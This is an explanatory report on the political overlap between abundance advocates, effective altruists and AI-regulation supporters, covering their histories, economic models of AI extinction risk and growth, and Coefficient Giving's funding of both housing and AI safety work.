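# Abundance advocates, effective altruists and supporters of AI regulation: where their coalitions overlap

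## The three movements and what would count as a realignment

The abundance movement, effective altruism and the campaign to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) began separately but are now involved in the same American political disputes. Abundance advocates want the United States to build more housing, energy and technology, and they blame rules and procedures for the shortage. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good, and since 2016 their largest funder has put hundreds of millions of dollars into preventing disasters from advanced AI. Supporters of AI regulation are a larger and looser group, ranging from teachers' unions to religious conservatives, who want binding rules, often for largely unrelated reasons.

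By the summer of 2026, party labels were a poor guide to people's positions on AI. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described centrist and progressive Democrats working out their differences over data centers, Tea Party veterans protesting against data centers under a Republican president, and a progressive leader in Congress looking for common ground with libertarians on surveillance. Whether such combinations amount to a realignment depends on what that word means and who the groups are.

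### Effective altruism and the AI safety field

Effective altruism is the oldest of the three under its present name, which dates from around 2011. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, the philosopher William MacAskill recalls that Giving What We Can, a group of charitable donors in Oxford, was growing, and that the launch of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice project, had moved the conversation from charity to the wider question of how to live, so the people involved needed a word for this broader concern. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* splits the idea into two parts, working out how limited resources can do the most good and then acting on the answer.

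Nothing in that definition mentions AI, and the early money went to people in extreme poverty. The route from there to AI ran through an argument about the future, which Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, retraces. Leading effective altruists came to give more weight to people not yet born. Extinction would wipe out all of those lives at once, so preventing it rose up the list of priorities, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing such threat of the century. (Justen works at a journalism center that the movement's main funder supports, so this is a friendly account, though not an uncritical one.)

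Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now funds both AI safety and abundance work, but it was skeptical of AI safety at first. In 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute, which was co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who has done most to spread the fear that AI could kill everyone. Four years later Karnofsky had changed his mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he applied the three criteria that the foundation used for every cause. He rated AI extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness (how few others are working on it) and reasonable on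 tractability (how much extra effort can achieve). By Justen's count, the foundation has since directed more than $530 million to the cause.

Neglectedness explains much of what came next. Global health was already a vast field before effective altruists arrived. In a forum discussion, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one commenter offered the crude estimate that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health worldwide. AI safety had no comparable outside field for them to join. Another commenter wrote that it "grew up inside EA" and predicted that it would eventually form its own ecosystem.

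In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for the movement's organizers, MacAskill (2025) wrote that by October 2025 AI safety had its own momentum and institutions, and that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. He reported that some people in the newer field regard the older movement as a legacy that will fade, and don't mind. At some employers, technical safety researchers could start on about $1 million a year, including equity, a long way from the 2011 culture of pledging one's income. MacAskill gives no counts of groups or members, and he has a stake in the older movement, which he wants to take up neglected questions such as AI-enabled coups and the welfare of digital minds. Still, his observation is easier to believe because he is conceding ground to the newer field.

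The AI safety field also changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began supporting it, and its campaigners began to worry about mass job loss and the concentration of power as well as extinction. Facts about effective altruist donors in 2016 are therefore weak evidence about AI safety campaigners in 2026.

AI safety people have long tended to like technology. Yudkowsky started out in the 1990s on a mailing list of techno-optimists and wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding. Justen describes today's typical safety advocate as generally pro-tech and someone who enjoys riding in driverless taxis.

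### The abundance movement

Thiel also appears early in the history of the abundance movement. In 2011 he complained that "we wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", the length of a tweet at the time. In *Abundance of what?*, Lindsey (2025) treats that line as the origin of a "progress" movement among people who had been optimistic about American technology until slow productivity growth after the Great Recession shook their confidence. The economist Tyler Cowen also published *The Great Stagnation* in 2011.

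In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, gave the movement a program by proposing a discipline of "Progress Studies" to understand progress and speed it up. Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), Cowen's excerpt from their essay in The Atlantic, defines progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that nobody studied it as a whole. Anyone who wanted to know how to select and train talented students, for example, would have to combine work from psychometrics, sociology, anthropology and economics, whose researchers don't necessarily go to the same conferences. Collison keeps a list of what followed, which includes the magazine Works in Progress and several newsletters. The people involved were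 mostly readers and writers, with no obvious body of voters behind them.

The abundance movement drew its campaigners from housing, where they had started earlier. In early 2014 Sonja Trauss and three others began writing to San Francisco's planning commission in favor of every project before it, as she told Quartz in *Yes in my backyard*. Governing's *Housing Shortages Create an Alternative to NIMBYism* (2025) describes how the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement developed after that. Technology executives, whose employees could not find affordable housing, provided early funding. Activists founded a group in 2015 to sue suburbs that failed to meet their obligations under state housing law, then a statewide lobby, California YIMBY, in 2017. Its head, Brian Hanlon, had concluded that policy responds to organized interests rather than the median voter, so the people who would gain from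 new housing had to organize. The movement's argument spread widely because it could appeal to liberals as a way to provide more homes for low-income people and to conservatives as a way to reduce regulation. Oregon loosened single-family zoning in 2019 and California did so in 2021, and a Republican senator from Indiana named a bill after the movement.

The journalist Derek Thompson joined the two strands in January 2022 in The Atlantic's *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems*. The essay begins with him waiting in line for a COVID test, then extends the housing diagnosis to doctors, immigrants and solar panels, all of which the country had too few of, and calls for an "abundance agenda". In 2025 Thompson and Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, published the book *Abundance*, which blames much of the shortage on what they call "chosen scarcity". Thompson said in Publishers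 Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals* that he first had medical supplies, housing and energy in mind, and that reporting for the book led him to extend the idea to science and technology more broadly.

Two complaints unite the abundance movement more than any ideology does. According to *Varieties of Abundance* (Teles, 2025), a paper for the Niskanen Center think tank, they are that established interests, such as homeowners or licensed doctors, bend the rules to keep newcomers out, and that government has lost the ability to carry out complex tasks. Teles sorts the movement into six types that share these complaints.

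On the left, supporters of "Red Plenty" want public enterprise and union-built nuclear plants, while supporters of "Cascadian Abundance" want to build clean energy and dense cities very quickly. In the center are "Liberal Abundance", where he puts Klein and Thompson, and a moderate Democratic version that adds a tougher line on crime and the border. On the right are "Dynamism", a libertarian strand that includes Cowen, and "Dark Abundance", whose supporters are close to the technology investors in Donald Trump's coalition and treat American supremacy in AI as a tool of foreign policy.

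Teles calls these ideal types and admits that some are guesses about the future. He also forecast a quarrel between members who want more digital technology, especially AI, and members who want to build in the physical world and would suppress some digital products to do so. You can't infer someone's view of an AI bill from the abundance label alone, and the movement's writers have taken different positions. Adding to the confusion, the investors who fund the campaign against AI regulation also use the word "abundance" for what they expect AI to bring.

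Critics on the left explain the abundance movement more simply. *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) reports on a leaked fundraising pitch and argues that technology elites orchestrate the project. *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026), written by a producer of the movement's annual conference, reads the exposé as putting abundance philanthropy in the tens of millions of dollars a year, and calls that trivial beside roughly $9 billion for the climate movement. But the producer also concedes, more importantly for this report, that the movement is often aligned with the interests of capital.

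### Supporters of regulation

Supporters of AI regulation have no founding essay. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide updated three days after the November midterms, lists six groups in AI politics: the tech right (the investors and officials who oppose most rules), AI safety, AI ethics, left-leaning "AI Populists", "MAGA Populists" and a set of pragmatists who shape the text of bills. The guide is useful on money but covers consumer, civil rights and religious groups in less detail, so this section sorts the coalition by what each part fears.

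Unions fear for jobs and wages. Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026), an opinion piece, makes their case by reporting that the share of the economy going to wages had fallen from above 65 percent in 1947 to a record low of 52.9 percent by mid-2026. Most of that period came before modern AI, so the figure helps explain why workers expect to lose out but is little evidence of what AI has done so far.

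Consumer and privacy advocates worry about what companies do with personal data. In August 2024, a Democratic polling firm asked voters what the Federal Trade Commission should work on. It found that 87 percent supported action on data security and only 29 percent supported suing Meta over its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, reports these figures and notes that the poll was commissioned partisan research.

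Civil rights advocates took up AI because of evidence of discrimination. Research in 2016 found racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing. A camp of scholars formed around such findings, including Timnit Gebru, whom Google controversially fired in 2020. They influenced the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Many in this camp resented the attention that the risk of human extinction got in 2023, because they thought it distracted from harms already happening. Justen finds that the left-leaning coalition that absorbed them dislikes AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do.

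Child-safety and religious groups are strongest on the right. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said the president needed to hear from the pro-family and child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers. The child-safety and religious groups fear that AI will harm children and weaken family life and faith.

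Populists of both parties overlap with all of these and add an enemy. For Gage's AI Populists the problem is who controls the technology, and their political committees draw on teachers' unions and employees of the AI industry. On the right, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon attacks "tech bros", and a group called Humans First, which a longtime Tea Party figure chairs, wants an "America First AI policy". (People familiar with the administration told Axios that the group has no influence there, and conservative outlets have disowned it.)

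AI safety campaigners are also part of this coalition, and their particular fear is loss of control over advanced AI. The members all want rules but differ on which problems the rules should address, so a rule that satisfies one of them, such as one on chatbots for children, may do nothing for another.

### Realignment, and alliance on an issue

Political scientists use "realignment" to mean a lasting change in which voters belong to which party and in the issues that divide the parties. The standard account of how a new issue can cause one is Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989), which is about race. As Saunders summarizes it, party leaders took opposing positions on race after 1964, and voters followed them. Before that, American parties divided mainly over economics, and many social conservatives voted Democratic because of their economic interests. Race cut across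 that economic divide and, over time, changed what divided the parties.

Saunders, a political scientist, has argued since a 1998 article with Alan Abramowitz that this account is right about what triggers a realignment but only half right about how it happens. He says voters already held fairly consistent views and sorted themselves once the parties had become distinct enough to choose between. If leaders drive realignment, AI will divide the parties however the leaders decide. On Saunders's view, people will instead end up with the party that matches what they already think about technology, jobs and regulation, regardless of who is running policy at the moment.

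Either way the parties have to take opposite sides first, and in 2026 they had not. Saunders argues that the AI dispute cuts across party lines, with Bernie Sanders and Senator Josh Hawley on the critical side and Vice President JD Vance and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman on the other. He limits the claim to politicians, donors and policy staff, because voters in the Pew polling he cites ranked AI well below inflation or health care. That caution now looks a little dated, since 56 percent of voters in the November 2026 NBC exit poll that Gage reports called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible, because voters can consider AI a major factor and still rank it below other issues, but the dispute is no longer limited to insiders.

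An alliance on a single issue requires much less of its members. Progressives and libertarians in Congress have worked together against government surveillance for years while opposing each other over taxes and spending. Allies need not even approve of each other. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress Action said that ideally no AI-industry political committee would exist, but that he preferred having some of the money on the side of regulation. Shared anger can also be mistaken for agreement on policy. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, and Hawley both attack the big technology companies, but Saunders points out that her remedy was to block mergers, while his bills deal with platforms' legal immunity and TikTok.

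For movements, as opposed to parties, a realignment would be a lasting change in the groups that vote, give money and campaign together across many issues. Evidence for it would therefore come from issues that did not bring the groups together. If AI safety donors and teachers' unions began to back the same candidates over housing or taxes, and continued after an AI law had passed, that would be a realignment. The closest development so far may be a split in Trump's coalition. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes nationalist populists and technology investors in that coalition falling out over both AI and skilled immigration. A split over several issues is harder to repair than one over a single bill, but we can't tell from it whom the populists will join.

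Some abundance thinkers have hoped for a realignment of their own. In 1998 the writer Virginia Postrel predicted that the great conflict of the next century would be between "dynamism" and "stasism" instead of left and right. Teles, in a conversation in the Niskanen Center's *Future of Abundance*, still thinks that is a pretty good dividing line. AI safety fits it badly, because someone who wants apartment towers approved in a month and the most capable AI models held back for years is a dynamist on housing and a stasist on AI.

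### Four kinds of overlap

People who say two movements are "really the same" or are merging usually mean one of four things, and each requires different evidence.

Shared money means the same donors fund both movements. Grant records and campaign filings show this fairly well, and there may soon be more of it. MacAskill expects people with stakes in AI companies to donate billions of dollars more, and the abundance conference's producer, writing in Breakthrough Journal, is counting on much the same fortunes. Shared people means the same individuals found, staff or represent both movements. The obvious example is Scott Wiener, the California legislator who carried YIMBY bills and later won a seat in Congress with help from AI safety money.

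Shared policy positions means support for the same bills, as seen in votes, testimony and endorsements. This is the hardest of the four to fake and matters most to a legislator counting votes. Shared audiences means that the same members of the public read, follow or vote for figures in both movements, which only surveys and network data can show. Even then, following a writer doesn't always indicate support, since some people do it in order to argue.

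None of these implies the others. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a group that wants construction approved faster and $1 million to a group that works on AI safety. That year the legislature considers three bills, which would exempt data centers from environmental review, require AI companies to publish safety plans, and forbid cities to regulate AI. The construction group supports the first and third and opposes the second, and the safety group does the reverse. A chart of grants would show a strong link between the two groups, even though they disagree on all three bills. The donor is still consistent, because she wanted cheaper apartments and more cautious AI companies, and no housing bill came up that year.

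## The dispute between growth advocates and people who fear extinction

People who agree about housing disagreed about AI before there were any AI bills. In May and June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, writers from progress studies and effective altruism argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether speeding up progress is good when some technology could end humanity. Economists have modeled the same question. Their models can't settle it, but they show that the answer depends heavily on a few numbers that nobody has measured.

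### The 2021 exchange

In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that progress advocates and effective altruists both see the Industrial Revolution as an enormous and underrated gain in human well-being. He added that effective altruists would list the hydrogen bomb alongside it as a turning point, because nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Progress advocates feared that growth would stop, while effective altruists tended to expect AI to speed it up anyway and feared that people would mismanage it. Daniel still thought the two outlooks were closer to each other than either was to any other popular worldview.

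Jason Crawford, founder of the progress organization The Roots of Progress, called this a good characterization and responded with questions. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* ("XR" is existential risk), Crawford (2021) compared humanity to people in a car on a highway. Both sides want to make the trip, and to go faster if the car won't crash. People who fear extinction want a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down, so they want to accelerate and consider steering secondary. Crawford asked whether there was anything the other side would refuse to give up for a slightly lower risk of extinction. He argued that if faster growth could end poverty a century earlier, forgoing that growth would be close to a global catastrophe.

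The strongest effective altruist argument is about time. One reply quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 calculation that, for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Daniel added that physical limits constrain growth. Growing at 3 percent a year instead of 2 would make the world roughly a hundred times richer after 500 years, which is obviously worth having. But 10,000 years at current rates would multiply the economy by a 1 followed by 200 zeros, and the galaxy has only about a 1 followed by 70 zeros' worth of atoms. Exponential growth must therefore end early in a long future, however fast it is now, and extinction would prevent everything after that.

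That argument depends on a long future. Tyler Cowen had guessed, half joking, that advanced civilization has another 600 or 700 years, over which an extra point of growth matters a great deal. Crawford disagreed and hoped for millions or billions of years, but he distrusted any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by a gigantic number of future people. He also cared more about people who exist than about people who might, and doubted that slowing down would reduce the danger at all, since knowledge, infrastructure and wealth could be the best protection. In a later dialogue with Collier, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, he made the growth side's best historical point. Most inventive periods soon died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going, so it would be reckless to assume that progress will restart after a halt.

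Crawford had expected "a generalized fear of progress", but the replies were milder. One commenter wrote that energy, farming and most of medicine matter comparatively little for extinction, while AI and biotechnology matter a lot. Even on AI, the commenter preferred funding alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) to a diffuse effort to slow the technology, which others might then build elsewhere. Another reply argued that reducing existential risk is more neglected than progress. The world spends about 2 percent of its output on research and development. The philosopher Toby Ord's suggested target for reducing existential risk is 0.1 percent, which would have been about a thousand times what the world spent on it in 2021.

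So the dispute was then mostly about where to spend additional money. In *The Crux*, Nick Whitaker warned that describing progress advocates as driving history forward while effective altruists tried to stop it would misrepresent the actual disagreements. A dissenter on the progress side, the blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies, complained that the progress community "just is not reasoning very well about x-risk".

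### A model of the gamble

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, turned the trade-off into a sum. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks for how many years, T, society should use a powerful AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at rate g and brings a chance d of killing everyone. If consumption starts at 1, it reaches exp(gT) after T years, and the probability that humanity survives to enjoy it is exp(−dT). To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount forever after. Society then chooses the T that makes this product as large as possible:

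exp(−dT) × u(exp(gT))

Here u is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a given level of consumption, and being dead counts as zero.

Another year of AI carries a probability d of extinction and raises consumption by the proportion g. Society should stop when the expected loss from extinction equals the gain from consumption, which happens when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, has risen to g/d. By common estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so Jones starts the value at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

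With growth of 10 percent and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the ratio of growth to risk (g/d) is 10, so the AI should run until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption.

Suppose first that utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life after T years is then 6 + gT. Setting this equal to g/d gives T = 1/d − 6/g, or 100 − 60 = 40 years. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − exp(−0.4), about one in three.

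If each doubling of consumption instead adds only half as much well-being as the one before, which economists call a relative risk aversion of 2, utility becomes 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. It still starts at 6 but can never pass 7. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent above its starting level. At 10 percent growth, that takes about 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. Most of the difference comes from the ceiling on utility. If unlimited wealth can raise well-being only from 6 to 7, nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it.

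The answer is just as sensitive to the extinction risk. At 2 percent a year, g/d is 5. The value of life is already above 5, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes both the 1 percent and the 2 percent as completely made up, and no existing test of an AI system could distinguish between them.

In Jones's second model, AI can also lengthen life. Society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates how high that risk could be and still be worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

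| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable extinction risk, while better health changes it a great deal. A lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both reduce the chance of dying, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on how much people can enjoy extra money. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk when there are no health gains, but with those gains and infinite consumption it raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too. Crawford made a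 related point in 2021, when he said he might lean less toward speed if people already had immortality.

To get these figures, Jones assumes that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which is hard to accept. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, in which case they should accept less risk than the table allows.

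### The argument that growth makes the future safer

Jones's model assumes that a society faces no extinction risk if it leaves AI alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, had already rejected that assumption in *Securing posterity*, an essay for general readers in Works in Progress. He argued that stagnation is risky and that growth leads to safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) formalizes the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner thank both Cowen and Ord in the acknowledgments, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, helped fund the paper.

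The argument begins with existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If the chance of extinction in each present and future year is plotted as a curve, the area under it is the total risk that humanity will ever face. If the curve never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and the pace of technology can't make it more likely. If the curve does fall, faster progress shortens the dangerous period and shrinks the area. Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly danger might well be lower than it is today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

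They expect the curve to fall because safety is a luxury. Poor societies accept pollution in order to industrialize, and richer ones pay to clean it up, so the damage rises and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the growth of research spending on alternative energy as a possible real example. In the model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. Early on, the planner gives up nothing. Later, when people are rich and have more to lose, the sacrifices grow quickly enough to reduce the danger, even though new technology keeps adding to it.

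This good outcome requires two conditions. Society must be able to reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all new output on safety. People's enjoyment of consumption must also level off faster than in the logarithmic case; otherwise, safety spending never grows fast enough and extinction is eventually certain. The second condition also made Jones's society so cautious about AI. When extra consumption adds little to people's enjoyment, they have little reason to risk extinction for more of it, and for the same reason they will readily pay for safety once they are rich.

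Faster technological progress improves the odds of survival in this model, but not by much. In the paper's example, the danger today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the gain from a research program that cut the total risk by one point.

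The philosopher David Thorstad criticized a 2020 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. According to a forum *Summary* of his critique, he considered that version the best argument that the danger is temporary, but objected that it tied risk to consumption when technology is the more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made technology the source in the 2024 version, which they believe withstands his criticism.

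A harder question is whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new AI model is like a draw from an urn that contains a few deadly balls, drawing faster doesn't make any draw safer. *AI acceleration*, published in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, missed this when it argued that taking ten steps toward safe AI in five years instead of 20 reduces exposure to risk. That is correct if the danger accumulates with time. If it comes with each step, ten steps carry as much risk in five years as in 20, and perhaps more if the steps overlap and make each other more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in this case, although good policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps.

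They also assume that everything speeds up together. In one of their own counterexamples, safety policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of survival falls from above zero to zero. An AI boom that outpaces safety research and lawmaking resembles this case more than the one they assume. Their planner also chooses the best policy every year, which would be hard for Congress to do.

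The paper does not argue against regulation, since growth lowers risk in its model partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose writing could suggest that society should never sacrifice much for safety. A new version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) states the claim more carefully. Some rate of technological growth minimizes risk, and that rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, promptly recommended the paper in a post also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

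### Steering as well as accelerating

If the problem is that dangerous technologies may arrive before protective ones, an obvious remedy is to speed up the protective ones and slow down the dangerous ones. Bostrom named this differential technological development.

Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, defended the idea in her 2024 dialogue with Crawford. She pointed out that much of it consists of building things, such as monitors that detect viruses in wastewater, security for machines that make DNA, and far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Effective altruists want the lamps as a defense against an engineered pandemic, while progress advocates want them to reduce the number of workdays lost to ordinary respiratory disease.

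Crawford accepted the principle but doubted that it was being put into practice well. He heard far more people recommend steering in general than work out what to do in a particular field, and he thought that without that work the idea turns into generic calls to slow down or stop. Collier herself gave an example that is awkward for the idea. In the essay that introduced the term, Bostrom thought humanity might need to build human-level AI sooner to protect itself against self-replicating nanotechnology. Twenty years later, that ranking of the dangers looks wrong, and anyone who had acted on it would have sped up the technology that Bostrom's readers now fear most.

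Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a name that could appeal to techno-optimists. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed "d/acc", a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands mainly for defense, but also for decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin wants to speed up whatever makes defending easier than attacking, including vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to check claims online. He prefers tools that individuals and small groups can use themselves, because he also fears that a government or company could take control in the name of safety.

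This approach works better against pathogens and hackers than against an AI that is more capable than everyone defending against it. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin proposed legal liability for people who build, deploy and use AI. If that proved too weak, he favored giving the world a way to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. So even this sympathetic attempt to combine the two views includes an emergency measure that people who think AI is mostly safe will object to.

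### What the models leave out, and why housing is easier

Jones leaves out safety research, but notes that it might be best to delay AI until that research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden explored delay in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension for effective altruists. In 2025, after correcting an error in the code, he reported that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) focuses on safety research. It considers an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Running the current model creates danger every month, and training a stronger one creates danger with each advance, so pausing development removes only the second kind. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Gan assumes that computing power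 quadruples each year, so a company that spends a year on safety can then repeat its original research path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the freed computers for safety research.

In Gan's main scenario, which takes its numbers from a forecasting group's judgments, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A policy of this kind reduces that chance to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured its productivity.

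All of these models have one decision-maker, so they leave out races between companies or countries, even though the fear of losing to a less careful rival was among the better arguments for speed in the 2021 exchange. They also leave out who gets the money. In Jones's model, poor people should be keener on the gamble than rich people, because extra consumption does more for them. American politics in 2026 looks closer to the reverse, with wealthy investors pushing for speed and unions resisting, presumably because the investors expect to own the gains.

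Housing avoids nearly all of this. When Collier and Crawford discussed policy, they had no quarrel over apartments or environmental review. They parted over AI. Crawford supported testing models before release and monitoring them afterward, but opposed licenses for large training runs and any agency that must approve a model first. To someone who blames approvals for the housing shortage, such an agency looks like a planning commission for software. Collier replied that competent regulators can be good for an industry, as in aviation. She also called the overregulation of nuclear power a terrible mistake, and admitted that her own side could repeat it. (The abundance writers Derek Thompson and Matthew Yglesias returned to the question in 2026.)

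In Jones's terms, a new apartment building has an extinction risk of zero, so the question of when to stop for safety never comes up. A bad building harms a street, and the city can fix it or pull it down. Two people who both favor growth could therefore work together on zoning for a decade without discovering how they differ on AI. If one thinks AI's yearly extinction risk is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 2 percent, the first will want to continue for 40 years and the second will want to stop today. Even if they agree on the risk, they may differ over how much good extra wealth does, which is enough for one to want to continue for 40 years and the other for only four and a half.

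## Coefficient Giving, a funder of both causes

The philanthropy Coefficient Giving funds both faster growth and caution about AI, despite the disagreement over extinction risk. It is by far the biggest funder of AI safety work and was the first major funder of the YIMBY movement. It also publishes many of its grants and much of its reasoning, so more is known about its giving than about that of most donors.

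Coefficient Giving mostly chooses grants that other people fund. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in 2017 as Open Philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away came from the couple's fortune.

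When it took its present name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving turned its program areas into funds that outside donors can support separately (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A donor can therefore fund abundance work through Coefficient Giving without funding AI safety, or vice versa. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025.

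### What each cause receives

Both lines of giving date from 2015. Alexander Berger, now chief executive, ran the US policy program at the time. He made small grants to a renters' legal advocacy group, California YIMBY and the first YIMBYtown conference. The YIMBY movement was so new that these grants made his employer its biggest funder. By early 2025, the housing grants had reached almost $27 million. Grants since 2021 for innovation policy, which covers how governments fund and regulate research, had passed $20 million.

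These figures come from Berger and Reid's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (March 11, 2025). The new fund absorbed both programs, with at least $120 million promised over three years, nearly triple the earlier commitments. Its scope has since widened, and Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* lists housing, innovation policy, clean energy, clinical trials, government capacity, and building up the abundance and progress studies movements.

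It is less clear who paid. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* reports that half of the money, $60 million, came from Patrick Collison. But Berger and Reid wrote in their announcement that Good Ventures committed $60 million and that unnamed "other private funders" matched it. They thanked Collison separately for a contribution of unstated size. He may have given a great deal, but the wording suggests that several donors provided the second half. Berger told people who asked about the fund that Good Ventures' own giving in this area would rise only from about $15 million to about $20 million a year, so most of the expansion came from other donors.

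Several wealthy donors support the abundance movement through other channels, according to The New Republic. John Arnold, who made his fortune trading energy, has funded a network of abundance academics and a section of the news site Vox. Tyler Cowen's grant program, Emergent Ventures, started with money from Peter Thiel, and Renaissance Philanthropy, an early backer, with money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Collison funds an annual retreat in California.

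The AI program is much larger than the abundance fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the work), with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. An outside tally based on public grant lists comes to $400 million for 2025 and the same $1 billion for 2026. Justen's earlier total of $530 million is well out of date.

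If the abundance fund spends its money evenly over three years, it gives away about $40 million a year. AI safety received nearly nine times as much in 2025 and should receive about 25 times as much in 2026. One AI safety grant in 2026, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, was bigger than the abundance fund's whole budget. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, so roughly half would go to AI safety and 2 percent to abundance. Even so, the fund supplies a large part of the abundance movement's philanthropy if the producer of the abundance conference is right that it totals tens of millions of dollars a year.

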